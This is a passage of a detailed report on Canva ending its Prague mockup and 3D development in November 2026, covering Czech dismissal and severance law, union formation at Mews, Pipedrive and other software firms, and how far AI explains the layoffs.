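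It is unclear whether Canva cut jobs in Vienna. The city is in the same time zone as Prague and about as far from Sydney, so if distance was the main reason for closing Prague, Vienna was also at risk. If Vienna kept its staff, the Prague closure probably had more to do with that unit's size or products. Closing Vienna would have affected between 4% and 20% of the 1,271 people, depending on how many worked there.

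Canva also bought two companies in Britain that Keys mentions: Serif, which makes the Affinity design programs, and the chart maker Flourish. There are no figures by country, so the restructuring's effect on them is also unknown. Ingham, writing for a British business magazine, gives no separate number for Britain.

If Canva did keep a hub in Europe, staff from Prague could have moved there instead of to Australia. Vienna is about four hours from Prague by train, and Czech citizens need no visa or work permit to work in Austria. Moving to Sydney would mean a visa, a flight of about a day and often a new school for the children. Stan mentions only Sydney as a destination, while Ingham writes of "centralised hubs" in the plural.

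### What remains unknown about the closure

Perkins gave no figures for individual countries in Canva's published note, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the closure. The report that development in Prague was ending therefore still depends on Lupa.cz's information. Canva's general plan makes a closure plausible, but it would also fit a large cut that left a small Czech team in place.

Sedlák does not name anyone who was staying, and it is unclear whether Nekvinda, who had been country lead, was leaving. Sedlák mentions that some Canva employees could relocate, but only when describing the worldwide restructuring. If nearly everyone in Prague had received notice within days of the announcement, few can have had much time to consider a move. Canva may have offered relocation to a handful of people, or discussed it privately before the announcement.

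It is also unclear who took over the work. A team in Sydney could maintain the mockup generator, since it runs inside the main editor, but the 3D work would be harder to hand over. New engineers would need to learn why the Prague team had built its browser renderer as it did, and a few days is very little time for that. Canva would have had good reason to keep one or two engineers longer, which would fit Sedlák's wording.

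Mockups can remain in Canva after their developers have gone, because the templates are already in the library and the software can keep using them, for example to put a logo on a mug. Without maintenance, though, a change to the editor or to a web browser could eventually break the software. It is not clear from Perkins's announcement or Sedlák's article whether Canva will keep expanding the library, or what it plans for the Smartmockups name and any remaining separate service.

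## What the dismissed staff were owed

Canva promised everyone who was leaving "at least six months of salary, inclusive of statutory entitlements, regardless of location", according to the part of Perkins's note that Information Age quotes. Czech law already gives an employee with two years' service about five months' pay when an employer abolishes the job. The promise's value in Prague therefore depends on what Canva counted towards the six months.

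### Canva's departure package

*‘A master-class in how to handle layoffs’* (Lin, 2026) lists the other benefits. Departing staff would get career coaching, interview preparation and a year of LinkedIn Premium, and could keep their company MacBooks. They would also keep their healthcare cover for 12 months in countries where Canva already provided it. That probably mattered less in Prague than in the United States, because Czech residents have public health insurance whether or not they have a job.

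*Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Canva assigned some of its recruiters to review CVs and hold practice interviews. The company also planned an opt-in directory of departing staff to share with investors, partners and other industry contacts.

Canva removed the "vesting cliff" for dismissed staff who had joined within the past year, which let them keep part of their share grants. Technology companies often hand over shares in instalments, and a cliff means that anyone who leaves before their first anniversary gets none. Under a common schedule of 48 monthly instalments, someone leaving after nine months would normally lose the whole grant, but without the cliff they would keep 9/48 of it, or about 19%. Canva's own valuation had fallen by about a fifth over the year to August, which reduced the value of those shares.

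Canva also set up a fund to give departing staff $10,000 grants for a new business or project, without taking ownership in return. Applications close on 14 December. Lin reports that early applicants wanted to write a book, build a sustainable farming venture or go back to school. Canva has not said how many grants it will award, so applicants cannot be sure of getting one.

### Permitted grounds for dismissal

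A Czech employer can dismiss someone by notice only for a reason listed in section 52 of the Labour Code. Three of these reasons are organisational. The first two are that the employer, or part of it, closes or moves. The third is that the employee becomes redundant because the employer has decided to change its tasks or technology, cut staff to work more efficiently or reorganise in some other way. The remaining reasons concern the employee's health, suitability for the job or conduct.

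Ending development in Prague could count as closing part of the company or as making the staff redundant. Under the Labour Code, as published by the Czech labour ministry (MPSV), an employer can give notice to people who are ill, pregnant or on parental leave if it closes the part of the company where they work, but not if it only makes their jobs redundant. If Canva relied on redundancy, this protection might explain why Sedlák wrote that nearly all the staff had received notice, rather than all of them.

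MPSV also warns that replacing the person who holds a post is not an organisational reason for dismissal. Canva could abolish a 3D designer's job in Prague, but it could not use this ground to dismiss the designer and put another in the same job.

New employees have much less protection if their contracts include a trial period, which can last up to four months, or eight for managers. During the trial period, the employer can dismiss them in writing without giving a reason, and the job can end the same day. Suppose Canva filled the graphics job it advertised in Prague on 15 August and the engineer started in September. A four-month trial period would still have been running in November, and "a few days to leave" could have been literally true. That engineer would have had no legal right to notice pay or severance, so all six months would have come from Canva's offer.

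### Notice pay and severance

Most dismissed employees are entitled to at least two months' notice. Under the Czech law *Zákon č. 120/2025 Sb.* (2025), the notice period starts on the day the employee receives the notice and ends on the same date two months later. Notice received on 6 November 2026 would run until 6 January 2027.

Before June 2025, the notice period started on the first day of the following month. Under that rule, the same notice would have run from 1 December to 31 January, giving the employee 25 more days of pay. The change can shorten employment by up to a month, according to the Czech legal site epravo.cz. Employer and employee can agree in writing on a longer period or a different start.

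Severance comes on top of notice pay. An employee who loses a job for organisational reasons gets at least one month's average earnings for less than a year of service, two months' for at least one year but less than two, and three months' for two years or more. The minimum doesn't rise after that, so someone who had been with Smartmockups since 2016 would have the same legal minimum as someone who joined Canva in the summer of 2024. The employer must pay severance on the next regular payday after the employment ends, unless the two sides agree in writing on another date.

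Severance is also due when the employer and employee agree to end the employment for the same organisational reasons. They can choose any end date, including the day they sign, and the employer then has no notice period to pay for.

These rules cover employees only. Czech software companies also use self-employed contractors, whose entitlements depend on their contracts. It is unclear whether any of Canva's roughly 50 people in Prague were contractors.

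### How staff could leave in days and stay on the payroll

Employment continues until the notice period ends, according to a leaflet from the state labour inspectorate (Státní úřad inspekce práce, 2020). The employer does not have to provide work during that time, but it must still pay. Under section 208 of the Labour Code, an employee who is able to work but has nothing to do because of the employer normally receives full average earnings. The Code permits lower pay during some temporary stoppages, such as a machine breakdown or bad weather, but closing a development team is not such a stoppage. The 2025 amendment did not change this rule.

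The deadline Sedlák reported is therefore compatible with the law. An engineer given notice on 6 November could have lost access to email and Slack that evening, when Canva was closing the accounts, and still have remained an employee until 6 January.

An agreement could also mean a deadline of a few days, with employment ending that same week. No published report shows whether people in Prague left by notice or by agreement. Sedlák's word *výpověď* does not make this clear, because it has both a legal and an everyday meaning.

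### The rules on collective redundancy

If Canva dismissed nearly all of its Prague staff by notice, it also had to follow the rules on collective redundancy. These apply to an employer with 20 to 100 employees when at least ten people lose their jobs for organisational reasons within 30 days. Canva's Czech company had about 50 employees, so dismissing nearly all of them would have far exceeded that threshold. Departures by agreement also count, but only if at least five people leave by notice. An employer can therefore stay below the threshold by persuading almost everyone to leave by agreement.

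According to MPSV's *Hromadné propouštění (§ 62)*, the ministry's guide to the procedure, the employer must write to the trade union and the works council at least 30 days before giving anyone notice. If the company has neither, it must write to each employee who faces dismissal. It is not known whether the Prague staff had a union, though workers at some other Czech software companies were founding unions in response to layoffs.

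The letter must give the reasons for the dismissals, the number of people affected and their jobs, when the dismissals will happen, how the employer proposes to choose whom to dismiss, and what severance they will get. The employer must also inform the regional branch of the labour office at least 30 days before giving the first notice.

The consultation that follows is meant to reach an agreement on ways to prevent or reduce the dismissals, according to Eurofound's *Obligation to consider alternatives to collective dismissals* (2015), an entry in an EU agency's database. In Prague, an obvious subject would have been whether staff could move to another Canva office. The employer has to discuss such measures, but it can still go ahead with the dismissals if the talks fail.

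After making its decision, the employer must send the labour office a second report with that decision and the results of the talks. A dismissed employee's job cannot end until 30 days after that report arrives, unless the employee declines the extra time. According to epravo.cz, this protection still applies after the 2025 amendment.

The required 30 days between informing staff and giving notice are hard to reconcile with what Sedlák reported. To give formal notice on 6 November, Canva would have had to inform the staff or their representatives by 7 October, four weeks before Perkins announced the restructuring. That is possible, but no public evidence suggests that anyone in Prague knew so early. If Canva first informed them on 4 November, it could not give notice until 4 December, and the jobs would last until 4 February 2027.

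Most likely, staff learned in early November that they would lose their jobs, and Canva either planned to give formal notice later or offered them agreements. If so, Sedlák was using *výpověď* in its everyday sense.

The press reports on the closure do not mention a notification by Canva's Czech company. That is weak evidence that Canva did not send one, since the law requires the employer to notify the labour office and the staff, but not the public. The labour office's files would show whether and when it received a notification, which would also help to date the decision to close the unit.

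### An employee with four years' service

A hypothetical technical lead had worked for Canva in Prague for four years, earned 140,000 crowns a month (the middle of the range in an older Canva advertisement) and received two months' notice. The employee had no bonuses, so average earnings equalled salary.

The employee would get at least 280,000 crowns during the notice period and 420,000 crowns in severance, a legal minimum of 700,000 crowns, or five months' pay. Six months' salary is 840,000 crowns. If Canva counted notice pay as one of the "statutory entitlements" within the six months, its offer was worth 140,000 crowns more than the minimum, or one month's pay.

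If Canva did not count notice pay toward the 840,000 crowns, the employee would receive that sum plus 280,000 crowns for the notice period. The total would be 1,120,000 crowns, or eight months' pay, three months more than the law requires. The table makes the same comparison, in months of pay, for employees with shorter service.

| Length of service | Notice pay | Statutory severance | Legal total | Canva's addition if the six months include notice pay | Canva's addition if they do not |
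|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 year to less than 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years or more | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Canva's published wording does not make clear which calculation the company used. "Inclusive of statutory entitlements" most naturally covers everything the law requires an employer to pay on dismissal, including notice pay. But in the Czech Republic an employee on notice is still employed, and Canva's Czech managers may have treated notice pay as ordinary wages.

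Counting bonuses could eliminate even the one extra month. Canva promised a number of months' salary, but Czech law bases the required pay on average earnings, which normally include bonuses. If average earnings were 20% above basic salary, the five months' pay required by law would equal six months' basic salary, and an offer that included notice pay would add nothing to the legal minimum.

The package looks more generous by American standards than by Czech ones. Lin compares it with the technology industry's 2024 average of 11.2 weeks' severance, a figure from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Canva's six months, or about 26 weeks, are more than double that. In Prague, anyone with two years' service was already entitled to about 13 weeks of severance, plus the notice period.

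If the technical lead signed an agreement ending the job on 6 November, the law would require only the three months of severance, and Canva's six months would be twice that. The lead would give up two months of notice pay but could start another job the following Monday.

Refusing to sign might have been worth more to the employee if the formal procedure had only just begun. If consultation started on 4 November, the employee would receive one month's wages before notice, two months' pay during the notice period and three months' severance. That is six months' pay, the same as Canva's minimum offer, but the last of it would not arrive until after 4 February.

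Employees can also ask a court to declare a notice or an agreement invalid within two months of the day the job was due to end. For notice received on 6 November, the deadline is 6 March 2027. If the court finds the notice invalid and the employee has told the employer in writing that they want to keep working, the job continues and the employer owes pay for the time in between. Companies often offer departing staff extra money to give up such claims, but it is not known whether Canva did so in Prague.

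## Job cuts and new unions at other Czech software employers, autumn 2026

Two other software companies with staff in Prague, Mews and Pipedrive, had already announced job cuts when Canva announced its restructuring on 4 November. Employees at Mews and Pipedrive founded unions in response to their employers' cuts. JetBrains announced job cuts about a month after Canva.

### Mews

Mews makes online hotel software for bookings, check-in and other services. In 2026 it announced that it was cutting 15% of its roughly 1,350 jobs worldwide, or about 200, according to Brejlová's *Jednorožec Mews propouští* ("The unicorn Mews is laying off", where "unicorn" means a startup worth over $1 billion). No Czech figure is public. Josef Starýchfojtů, who runs product and technology at Mews, told Lupa.cz that the cuts affected all teams and regions but mostly spared people who deal directly with customers.

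Unlike Canva, Mews did not blame slower growth. It had raised $300 million earlier in the year, and Starýchfojtů called the cuts proactive, not a response to financial pressure. Its founder, Richard Valtr, argued that hotels spend many times more on services such as revenue management, purchasing and guest communication than on software, and that AI can now do much of this work. Mews wanted to sell hotels AI for these services, and Valtr said the company first had to become "AI-native" itself. It would keep hiring for certain roles.

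Czech employees of Mews announced their union on 26 October, shortly after the company announced the cuts. According to Sedlák's *Zaměstnanci českého jednorožce založili odbory* ("Employees of a Czech unicorn have founded a union"), they wanted a binding collective agreement and wanted management to hear the union before making decisions about staff, including layoffs and reorganisations. They also planned to keep in touch with colleagues abroad. Valtr replied that people at Mews had always been able to speak up and that he looked forward to their "thoughtful proposals". In the remarks Lupa.cz quoted, he did not commit to a collective agreement.

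The Mews union is a branch of ICT Union, a Czech trade union for IT and call-centre workers. ICT Union's *What do we do?* dates its founding to the summer of 2021, when it ran its first campaign, a petition for better home-working arrangements during the pandemic. People can join individually, and members who work for the same employer can set up a branch there.

### Pipedrive

Pipedrive makes software that salespeople use to track customers and deals. Its majority owner is the investment firm Vista Equity Partners. Pipedrive says more than 100,000 companies use its software. In October 2026 it had about 800 employees, roughly half of them in Estonia.

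On 29 October the Estonian broadcaster ERR reported on a letter to staff from Pipedrive's chief executive, Paulo Cunha. Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive plans sweeping cuts and fewer offices* (2026) summarises it in English. Cunha wanted fewer teams, management layers and locations, with most of the core teams in the same office. Managers would speak to every employee within two days about whether their job was at risk.

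Cunha wrote that small businesses increasingly ask AI which software to buy, so fewer reach Pipedrive's website through unpaid search results, while paid traffic is getting more expensive. Customers also expect sales software to record conversations, update data and do some of the work itself. Pipedrive had already reorganised product development and cut its running costs, which Cunha considered right but insufficient.

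Czech staff founded their union within ten days, which a Lupa.cz headline called "record time". ICT Union's *Statements* announced the union on 8 November and said that "some sources" put the worldwide cuts at 75% of employees.

On 24 November, Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive to lay off 236 employees in Estonia* (2026) gave more exact figures. It reported that the company was dismissing 62% of its 380 Estonian staff and planned to close its offices in Lisbon, with 220 employees, and Prague, with about 40. Developers in Berlin would also be affected, but the report did not say how many. The Estonian figure is precise because Pipedrive had notified the state unemployment fund of a collective redundancy. The figures for the other offices came from the business newspaper Äripäev.

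Pipedrive's cuts in Estonia, Lisbon and Prague add up to about 496 jobs, or 62% of the company. For the total to reach 75%, it would have to cut about 100 of the remaining 160 or so jobs elsewhere. That is possible, but no published figures confirm it.

Pipedrive once called the Prague office its third-biggest development centre, in a press release about a coding course through which it hoped to find local recruits. *Propouštění ve velkých technologických korporacích dopadá i na české „ajťáky“* (Matějková, 2026), an article in the business daily Hospodářské noviny, also reported on 7 December that Pipedrive would close the branch completely.

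### JetBrains

Around the first week of December, Lupa.cz reported job cuts at JetBrains, a company headquartered in Prague that it called a "Russian software phenomenon" (Sedlák, *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI*). JetBrains makes tools for programmers, including the Kotlin language and IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing and testing code.

JetBrains was offering staff money to leave voluntarily. Lupa.cz reported that the offer was half a year's pay, rising to as much as a year's pay for long-serving staff. The article does not say how many jobs JetBrains wanted to cut, in the Czech Republic or elsewhere. The company's Czech headquarters are a poor guide to how many of the cuts would be in the country, because its developers were mainly in Russia until it closed its offices there after the invasion of Ukraine. Many who relocated went to Serbia, Turkey or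 the United Arab Emirates, partly because Czech visas were hard to get.

Kirill Skrygan, the chief executive of JetBrains, said AI was changing "the way software is developed" and what customers wanted. Programmers who have an AI agent write their code have less need for a traditional editor. JetBrains made its first loss in 2025, in the hundreds of millions of crowns, although revenue rose to 16 billion crowns. The company was spending heavily on its own coding models and on servers with Nvidia chips, and planned to raise subscription prices in February 2027.

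Sedlák notes that voluntary departures at IT companies typically precede compulsory ones, which makes the offer hard for staff to judge. If JetBrains later dismissed someone with two years' service, Czech law would entitle them to about five months' pay, including the notice period, and they would have earned wages in the meantime. Six months' pay is therefore most attractive to people who expect to find another job quickly. The case for leaving is much stronger for someone who qualifies for a full year's pay.

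FTMO, a Prague company that runs an online platform where people trade with simulated money and can earn real rewards, said in mid-November that it would open 300 jobs in the Czech Republic over 14 months, 200 of them technical. That is more than three times as many jobs as Canva and Pipedrive together had in Prague. Marek Vašíček, FTMO's co-founder and technology chief, told Sedlák in *Firmy v Česku propouští kvůli AI* that the company had "more ideas than people" to build them. FTMO was looking for AI specialists and product engineers, so the jobs would not necessarily suit a 3D artist from Canva.

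### What a new union can do about dismissals

Czech staff can form a union quickly. Under the Labour Code, a union can act at a company once at least three of its members are employees there, and its rights begin the day after it notifies the employer. Staff who join an existing organisation such as ICT Union also don't have to register a new one.

The employer must then inform the union about planned reorganisations and consult it before giving anyone notice. The union can propose alternatives, such as paying people more to leave, but it generally can't stop the employer from going ahead.

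The one partial exception is that an employer needs the union's consent to dismiss a member of the union's committee during that person's term and for a year afterwards. If the union refuses, a court can still uphold the dismissal if it would be unreasonable to make the employer keep the person on.

The duty to consult still gives a union some leverage. An employer that fails to notify the union and the labour office of a collective redundancy risks fines or invalid dismissals, according to Pavlík's law-firm guide, *Collective Redundancies in the Czech Republic*. At the Linux company SUSE, the union has accused management of not properly consulting it about job cuts, Sedlák reported in *V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost*.

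Bargaining can achieve more, but it is slow. Microsoft's Czech staff announced their union in July 2024 and signed a collective agreement in August 2026. ICT Union's *Microsoft workers union successfully negotiated a collective bargaining agreement* lists significantly higher severance, pension contributions and clearer deadlines for communication between management and the union. The agreement also repeats many rights from the Labour Code, so that staff would keep them if the law became weaker. Müllerová's *Microsoft ukázal, že kolektivní vyjednávání funguje všude* ("Microsoft has shown that collective bargaining works everywhere", 2026) reports that the negotiations took nine months. Müllerová is active in ICT Union and presents the agreement as a model for other workplaces. Neither account gives the size of the severance increase.

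Nine months of negotiation would be too long for the Pipedrive staff. If their union had started negotiating on the day of its announcement, it would have reached an agreement in August 2027. But if Pipedrive began formal consultation on 24 November, it could give notice on 24 December, and the jobs could end on 24 February 2027. The union's best chance is probably a one-off severance deal, which Pipedrive might accept in return for a quick and undisputed closure. The Mews union has more time, since most of its potential members still have their jobs.

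A union can also help by explaining people's options, which does not require the employer's agreement. When the American parent of the recruitment company Monster became insolvent in 2025, Monster's Czech staff risked losing their final wages and severance. According to ICT Union's *Union actions during Monster insolvency* (2025), their union held meetings about how to claim from the state guarantee fund and whether to stay employed until the final court ruling or end their contracts at once.

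### Why programmers were joining

In *Chcete lepší důkaz paniky mezi ajťáky kvůli AI?* ("Want better proof of panic among IT people over AI?"), published in Hospodářské noviny on 9 November, Vlková (2026) attributes the new unions to a loss of security. Before the pandemic, an IT job meant a reliably above-average income and a reputation for being indispensable. Vlková writes that AI has since replaced some workers, while others are getting used to spending much of their time managing AI agents. She counted unions at nine technology companies, with Mews the newest, and expected more. Pipedrive, which was not yet on her list, would be the tenth.

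The timing at Mews and Pipedrive only partly supports this explanation. Both unions followed job cuts, but staff facing redundancy have reason to organise whatever caused the cuts. Some of the older branches began for other reasons or before AI became the usual explanation for layoffs. Infosys employees, who announced their union in November 2024, said they had been working on it for a long time. Staff at the travel company Expedia joined in April 2024 after layoffs that ICT Union said had "left a bitter taste". Fear of AI has probably sped up a movement that was already growing.

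### Canva and Pipedrive compared

No union was reported at Canva in Prague. In an article on the closure, Sedlák mentioned that staff at some companies had responded to layoffs by founding unions, but did not say that Canva's had. ICT Union had announced no Canva branch by late November, though individual employees may have joined the union. If most of Canva's Prague staff really had only a few days left, they had less time to organise than staff at Pipedrive.

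The same article links to Lupa.cz's report on the Pipedrive union, which ICT Union announced on Sunday 8 November. Unless Lupa.cz had that news early, its Canva article appeared in the calendar week after Perkins's note. The "few days to leave" would then have run past the date when Canva planned to close departing employees' accounts.

Canva and Pipedrive were both closing small Prague sites while bringing their teams together in fewer places.

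| | Canva | Pipedrive |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring made public | 4 November 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Employees worldwide | about 5,800 | about 800 |
| Employees in Prague | about 50 | about 40 |
| Prague's share of the company | 0.9% | 5% |
| Other offices reported to be closing | none | Lisbon (220 people) |
| Plan for the remaining teams | more product teams in Sydney | most core teams in the same office |
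| Union in Prague | none reported | announced 8 November |

Cunha also gave reasons similar to Perkins's, saying the company should work more like the startup it had once been, with fewer layers of management.

Pipedrive closed its Prague office even though it had teams nearby in Tallinn, because Cunha wanted people in the same office. Tallinn is only one hour ahead of Prague, so Pipedrive's staff had none of the overnight delays that Canva's Prague engineers faced when they wrote to Sydney.

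A small office also costs more per person to run, because it needs premises, local managers and someone who knows Czech employment law whether it has 40 people or 200. Closing the office removes those costs, but cutting half the staff leaves most of them in place, which may be why both companies closed their Prague offices instead of shrinking them. However, size did not protect the Lisbon office, which had more than five times as many people as Pipedrive's Prague office.

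Pipedrive was cutting most of its workforce and could hardly have kept every office, whereas Canva was making a much smaller change relative to its size and could easily have afforded to keep 50 people in Prague. Pipedrive's example makes it more plausible that location mattered at Canva, but it can't show whether Canva also wanted to spend less on mockups and 3D.

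## How Czech media explained the cuts, and how far AI was the cause

Czech journalists often mentioned AI when they explained the software job cuts of autumn 2026, but they gave it very different roles. The headline on Sedlák's article for Lupa.cz presented Canva as another victim of the AI market. The article gives four reasons for the changes, each in one short sentence. Sedlák attributes two of them to Canva or Perkins: events in the market, and Perkins's wish for Canva to work flexibly again. He gives no source for the other two, that companies were under pressure from AI and that Canva was investing in AI tools and needed capital. All four reasons are about Canva as a whole, so they don't explain why it ended development in Prague in particular.

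CDR.cz did not mention Prague. Drawing on a report by the American site TechCrunch, it put the restructuring down to slower growth, the cost of AI, and competition from ChatGPT, Gemini and other services that make pictures or presentations without a traditional editor. The article's author thought it odd that Canva's managers no longer considered profit and growth enough.

In Hospodářské noviny, Matějková wrote about the whole industry, under a web title that began "Higher profit with fewer people". Her two examples were Pipedrive and SAP, Europe's most valuable software company, which planned to cut at least 10,000 jobs, about 9% of its workforce, to prepare for the AI era. The summary above the article says that companies are relying more on cheaper AI and investing less in people. According to the more cautious photo caption, companies hope that AI will let fewer employees do more work,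 but they don't yet know whether it will.

AI had raised Canva's costs that year, so "cheaper AI" describes its situation poorly. Perkins's note to staff never names generative AI. Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026) notes this, but also cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that the restructuring would set Canva up to build AI products. The Information's headline, *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems*, links the layoffs and the rollout problems in time, but the sentence the article quotes from Perkins is about simplifying layers, merging overlapping responsibilities and getting the right mix of skills.

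Perkins's silence about AI is weak evidence that it was irrelevant to the cuts. Canva sells AI tools and was considering a stock-market listing, so it had little reason to announce that rivals' AI was hurting it. The company had also reportedly told staff that its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs.

### SUSE's 10% cut

Shortly before, Sedlák had been more suspicious when another company attributed its cuts to AI. Around the start of November, the German company SUSE, the largest independent developer of Linux and open-source software, was cutting 10% of its staff and gave the rise of AI and automation as its reason. According to the headline on Sedlák's article, the real reason might be different.

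SUSE had about 2,400 employees, so up to 240 stood to lose their jobs. Its Czech branch is one of its two most important, with developers, sales staff, managers and people who run its servers. The branch had 181 employees in September. Unnamed sources told Lupa.cz that 14 of them, just under 8%, were leaving so far. One had already resigned, and the other 13 were leaving against their will. SUSE had recently offered voluntary departures, but few staff had accepted.

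The private equity fund EQT, which owns SUSE, had been looking for a buyer for some time, in a deal that could be worth billions of dollars. Lupa.cz reported that the cuts may have been connected with the sale, because EQT needed to make the company attractive. Buyers often value a business at a multiple of its yearly profit. In a hypothetical case, a cut that saved €20 million a year would add €240 million to the price if the buyer paid 12 times profit. EQT would gain this even if AI could do none of the work of the people who were cut, provided the buyer believed that SUSE could manage without them.

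Sedlák cites no document linking the cuts to the sale. The two reasons can both be true, because an owner who wants to cut costs before a sale will look for work that software can take over. But the sale also gives SUSE's owner a motive for the cuts that doesn't depend on what AI can do.

The SUSE union, which Czech staff had founded that spring, complained that management had not met all the Labour Code's requirements, especially on consultation. For an employer with 101 to 300 people, the collective redundancy rules apply only if at least 10% of staff lose their jobs, which would mean 19 people at SUSE's Czech branch. Only 14 were leaving, so the complaint may concern the ordinary duty to consult a union before each dismissal.

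The journalist covering the cuts at SUSE doubted the company's claim that AI was to blame. Canva's note didn't mention AI, and it was the journalist who blamed it for the cuts there. Someone who read only the two headlines would probably think AI had more to do with the cuts at Canva, although SUSE was the only one of the two companies to blame AI.

### AI doing the staff's work

When a company cuts jobs "because of AI", this can mean that AI now does the employees' work, that rival AI products are taking the company's customers, or that its own AI features cost too much to run. A company may also concentrate its teams and remove layers of management for reasons unrelated to AI. These explanations can all be true at once, but each would show up differently in Prague.

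Canva's managers provided the best evidence for the first explanation. In the spring, Obrecht called Anthropic's pace of product releases "the new bar", and Canva was grading its engineers on their AI skills. It had laid off most of its technical writers in 2025. Information Age reported that generative tools were also changing the skills Canva needed and how it structured its teams.

If AI had taken over the work in Prague, Canva would probably have stopped replacing people who left, then cut junior posts, and kept a few experienced engineers to direct the AI and check its output. Something like this was happening at other Czech software companies.

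### The Lupa.cz survey and Czech hiring data

In the autumn, after Mews employees had announced their union, Lupa.cz published Brejlová's article *Firmy v Česku už kvůli AI nenabírají, nebo rovnou propouštějí* ("Companies in the Czech Republic are no longer hiring because of AI, or are laying people off outright"). It reported the results of a survey that ASWA, an association of software agencies, had conducted among its members. The survey included a question from Lupa.cz about how AI affected the size of their teams.

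Some of the 11 firms in the sample had already dismissed people whose work AI had taken over. They cut 13 posts in total, mostly held by juniors and less experienced developers. Others were choosing not to fill posts that they would once have filled. Many firms said that AI wrote more than half of their code. Brejlová gives no percentages for the answers on team size, and in a sample this small, one firm's answer would change a percentage by about nine points.

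Thirteen posts is a small number for such a strong headline. The survey has one advantage over most reports of AI layoffs, because the firms described specific jobs whose work AI had taken over. Software agencies are also likely to feel the effect early, because they write code to order and a client who can produce most of a program with AI needs to buy fewer hours from them. Canva earns money from subscriptions, so it would not lose revenue in that way.

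Alongside the survey, Brejlová cites a much larger analysis by Alister, a project of the Czech investment fund Miton that tracks people working in IT. In 2025, nine in ten of the larger Czech technology firms did not expand their development teams. Just under a third shrank, which Alister defines as replacing fewer than 70% of the people who left, so a firm that lost ten developers and hired eight would not count as shrinking.

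Only 14 of the 320 firms with at least 30 developers, or about 4%, had a wave of departures within a single month. At the other shrinking firms, people left voluntarily and the company didn't replace them. "Headcount has frozen," said Markéta Pařízek, who built Alister. She saw no great wave of layoffs and no growth.

Alister also measures how soon people find new work. It follows about 12,000 departures a year in a database of roughly 220,000 people, including product and project managers, and checks whether a new employer appears on each person's profile within three months. In 2025, this happened 8% less often than the average for 2018 and 2019. The measure doesn't count anyone who starts a job without updating their profile, and the 2025 figure predates the cuts at Mews, Pipedrive and Canva.

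Other Czech figures suggest that beginners have it hardest. Svoboda (2026), in *Mladým se hledá práce stále hůř. Nástup umělé inteligence nahrává zkušenějším*, reports that nearly half of Czech companies are limiting their hiring of juniors while the value of experienced workers rises. Brejlová, in *Pohledem juniora v IT*, found from junior developers' own accounts that they were sending out dozens of CVs for a few interviews at most, and that some were leaving the field. Mareš (2026), in *Ze 13 zájemců na jednu pozici je nyní 32*, reported in July that the number of applicants per technology job had risen from 13 to 32. AI also makes it much easier to send out applications, so the increase doesn't mean jobs were two and a half times as scarce.

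None of these figures separates the effect of AI from that of weak demand or high interest rates, which also stop companies hiring. They do show how Czech technology firms usually shrank, but the Prague unit differed by losing nearly everyone at once. Most of the jobs Canva had advertised there were for senior people, and it was still looking for a senior graphics engineer in August.

AI may have contributed to the cuts in a less direct way. If engineers in Sydney can use AI to learn and maintain an unfamiliar renderer, Canva needs fewer of the people who built it. A handover that once required several months and a team of ten might be possible with two or three people. This is an inference, and nothing public shows who took over the work or what tools they used. The explanation would be much weaker if Canva assigned a large new team to mockups and 3D.

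### Rival AI products

The case that competitors' AI hurt Canva is stronger. Hinchliffe describes a "double-whammy" in which people could use other AI tools to make pictures they had once made in Canva, while Canva had to pay for the AI features its own users expected. Obrecht had seen the danger in April, when he told Fortune (2026), "If we're not going to disrupt ourselves, then we're going to be disrupted".

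Novaknown's *Canva Hits 1,271 Jobs After Its Users Drifted to ChatGPT* (2026) cites Australian Financial Review data showing flat revenue all year and 12 million fewer monthly users. Novaknown is a minor site repeating another outlet's figures, so the numbers may be unreliable. If the decline was from the 265 million users Obrecht mentioned in April, it was about 4.5%.

Canva's revenue may have been nearly flat from one quarter to the next in 2026, even though the company reported 25.2% growth for the second quarter. That figure compares the quarter with the same one in 2025. Four quarters at the second quarter's level would bring in about 20% more than Canva's estimated revenue for 2025, in line with its lowered forecast.

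Some evidence points the other way. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the venture capital firm a16z had ranked Canva as the world's third-most-used AI product on the web in March. But the ranking covers the months before Canva AI 2.0 and OpenAI's new image model came out in April, so it can't show what happened afterwards.

If competition explains the closure in Prague, mockup use should have fallen, and Canva should have been losing interest in the product for some time. Canva has published no figures for mockup use, but it appears to have stayed interested in the product. In late 2025 it described the group's future as rooted in 3D, and it kept recruiting for the group. Competition could still have led to the closure by slowing the whole company's growth, even if mockups were doing well.

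### Can image models make mockups?

Someone with a logo can upload it to an AI image service and ask for a photograph of it on a mug, on a café table in morning light. The service doesn't need a ready-made mug template or an artist to model one. It can also show a hand holding the mug or a person wearing a shirt with the logo, while a template library can offer only scenes that someone has already made.

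A template takes the user's own design and bends, shades and places it by fixed rules, while an image model generates the whole picture, including its own version of the logo, and may alter a letter, a colour or the size. A shop selling printed mugs needs the picture to match what the customer will receive. If the model draws an 8 cm logo at the equivalent of 9 cm, the picture looks fine but is wrong. A seller with 20 designs and five shirt colours also needs 100 matching pictures, and separate requests to an image model may produce slightly different folds or lighting.

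These errors matter much less to someone who wants one attractive picture for social media. OpenAI's April model was better at useful designs such as posters, which need readable text and a controlled layout. Logos on products need these too. This suggests that by autumn 2026 image models could replace mockup templates for many casual users, who make up much of Canva's audience. Joe Foley makes the argument more broadly in Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech*, predicting that it will only get easier to ask an AI for design assets directly, though he does not discuss mockups.

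Among the Prague staff, artists who prepare blank objects are the most exposed to image models, because a model can produce a convincing blank mug and software like Adobe's can then wrap the real logo round it without redrawing the logo. Engineers who build 3D graphics for Canva's printing business are less exposed, because customers ordering a box or a business card want to turn it round and see exactly what they are buying. If image models had been the main reason for the closure, Canva would have had grounds to dismiss the artists and keep the graphics engineers. Sedlák reported that nearly everyone received notice, which does not fit that pattern.

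Canva may also have decided to replace the templates with its own AI, making mockups with Craft, the image model it introduced in 2026. AI would then have caused the closure with no rival involved. No published evidence shows that Canva decided this.

### The cost of AI features

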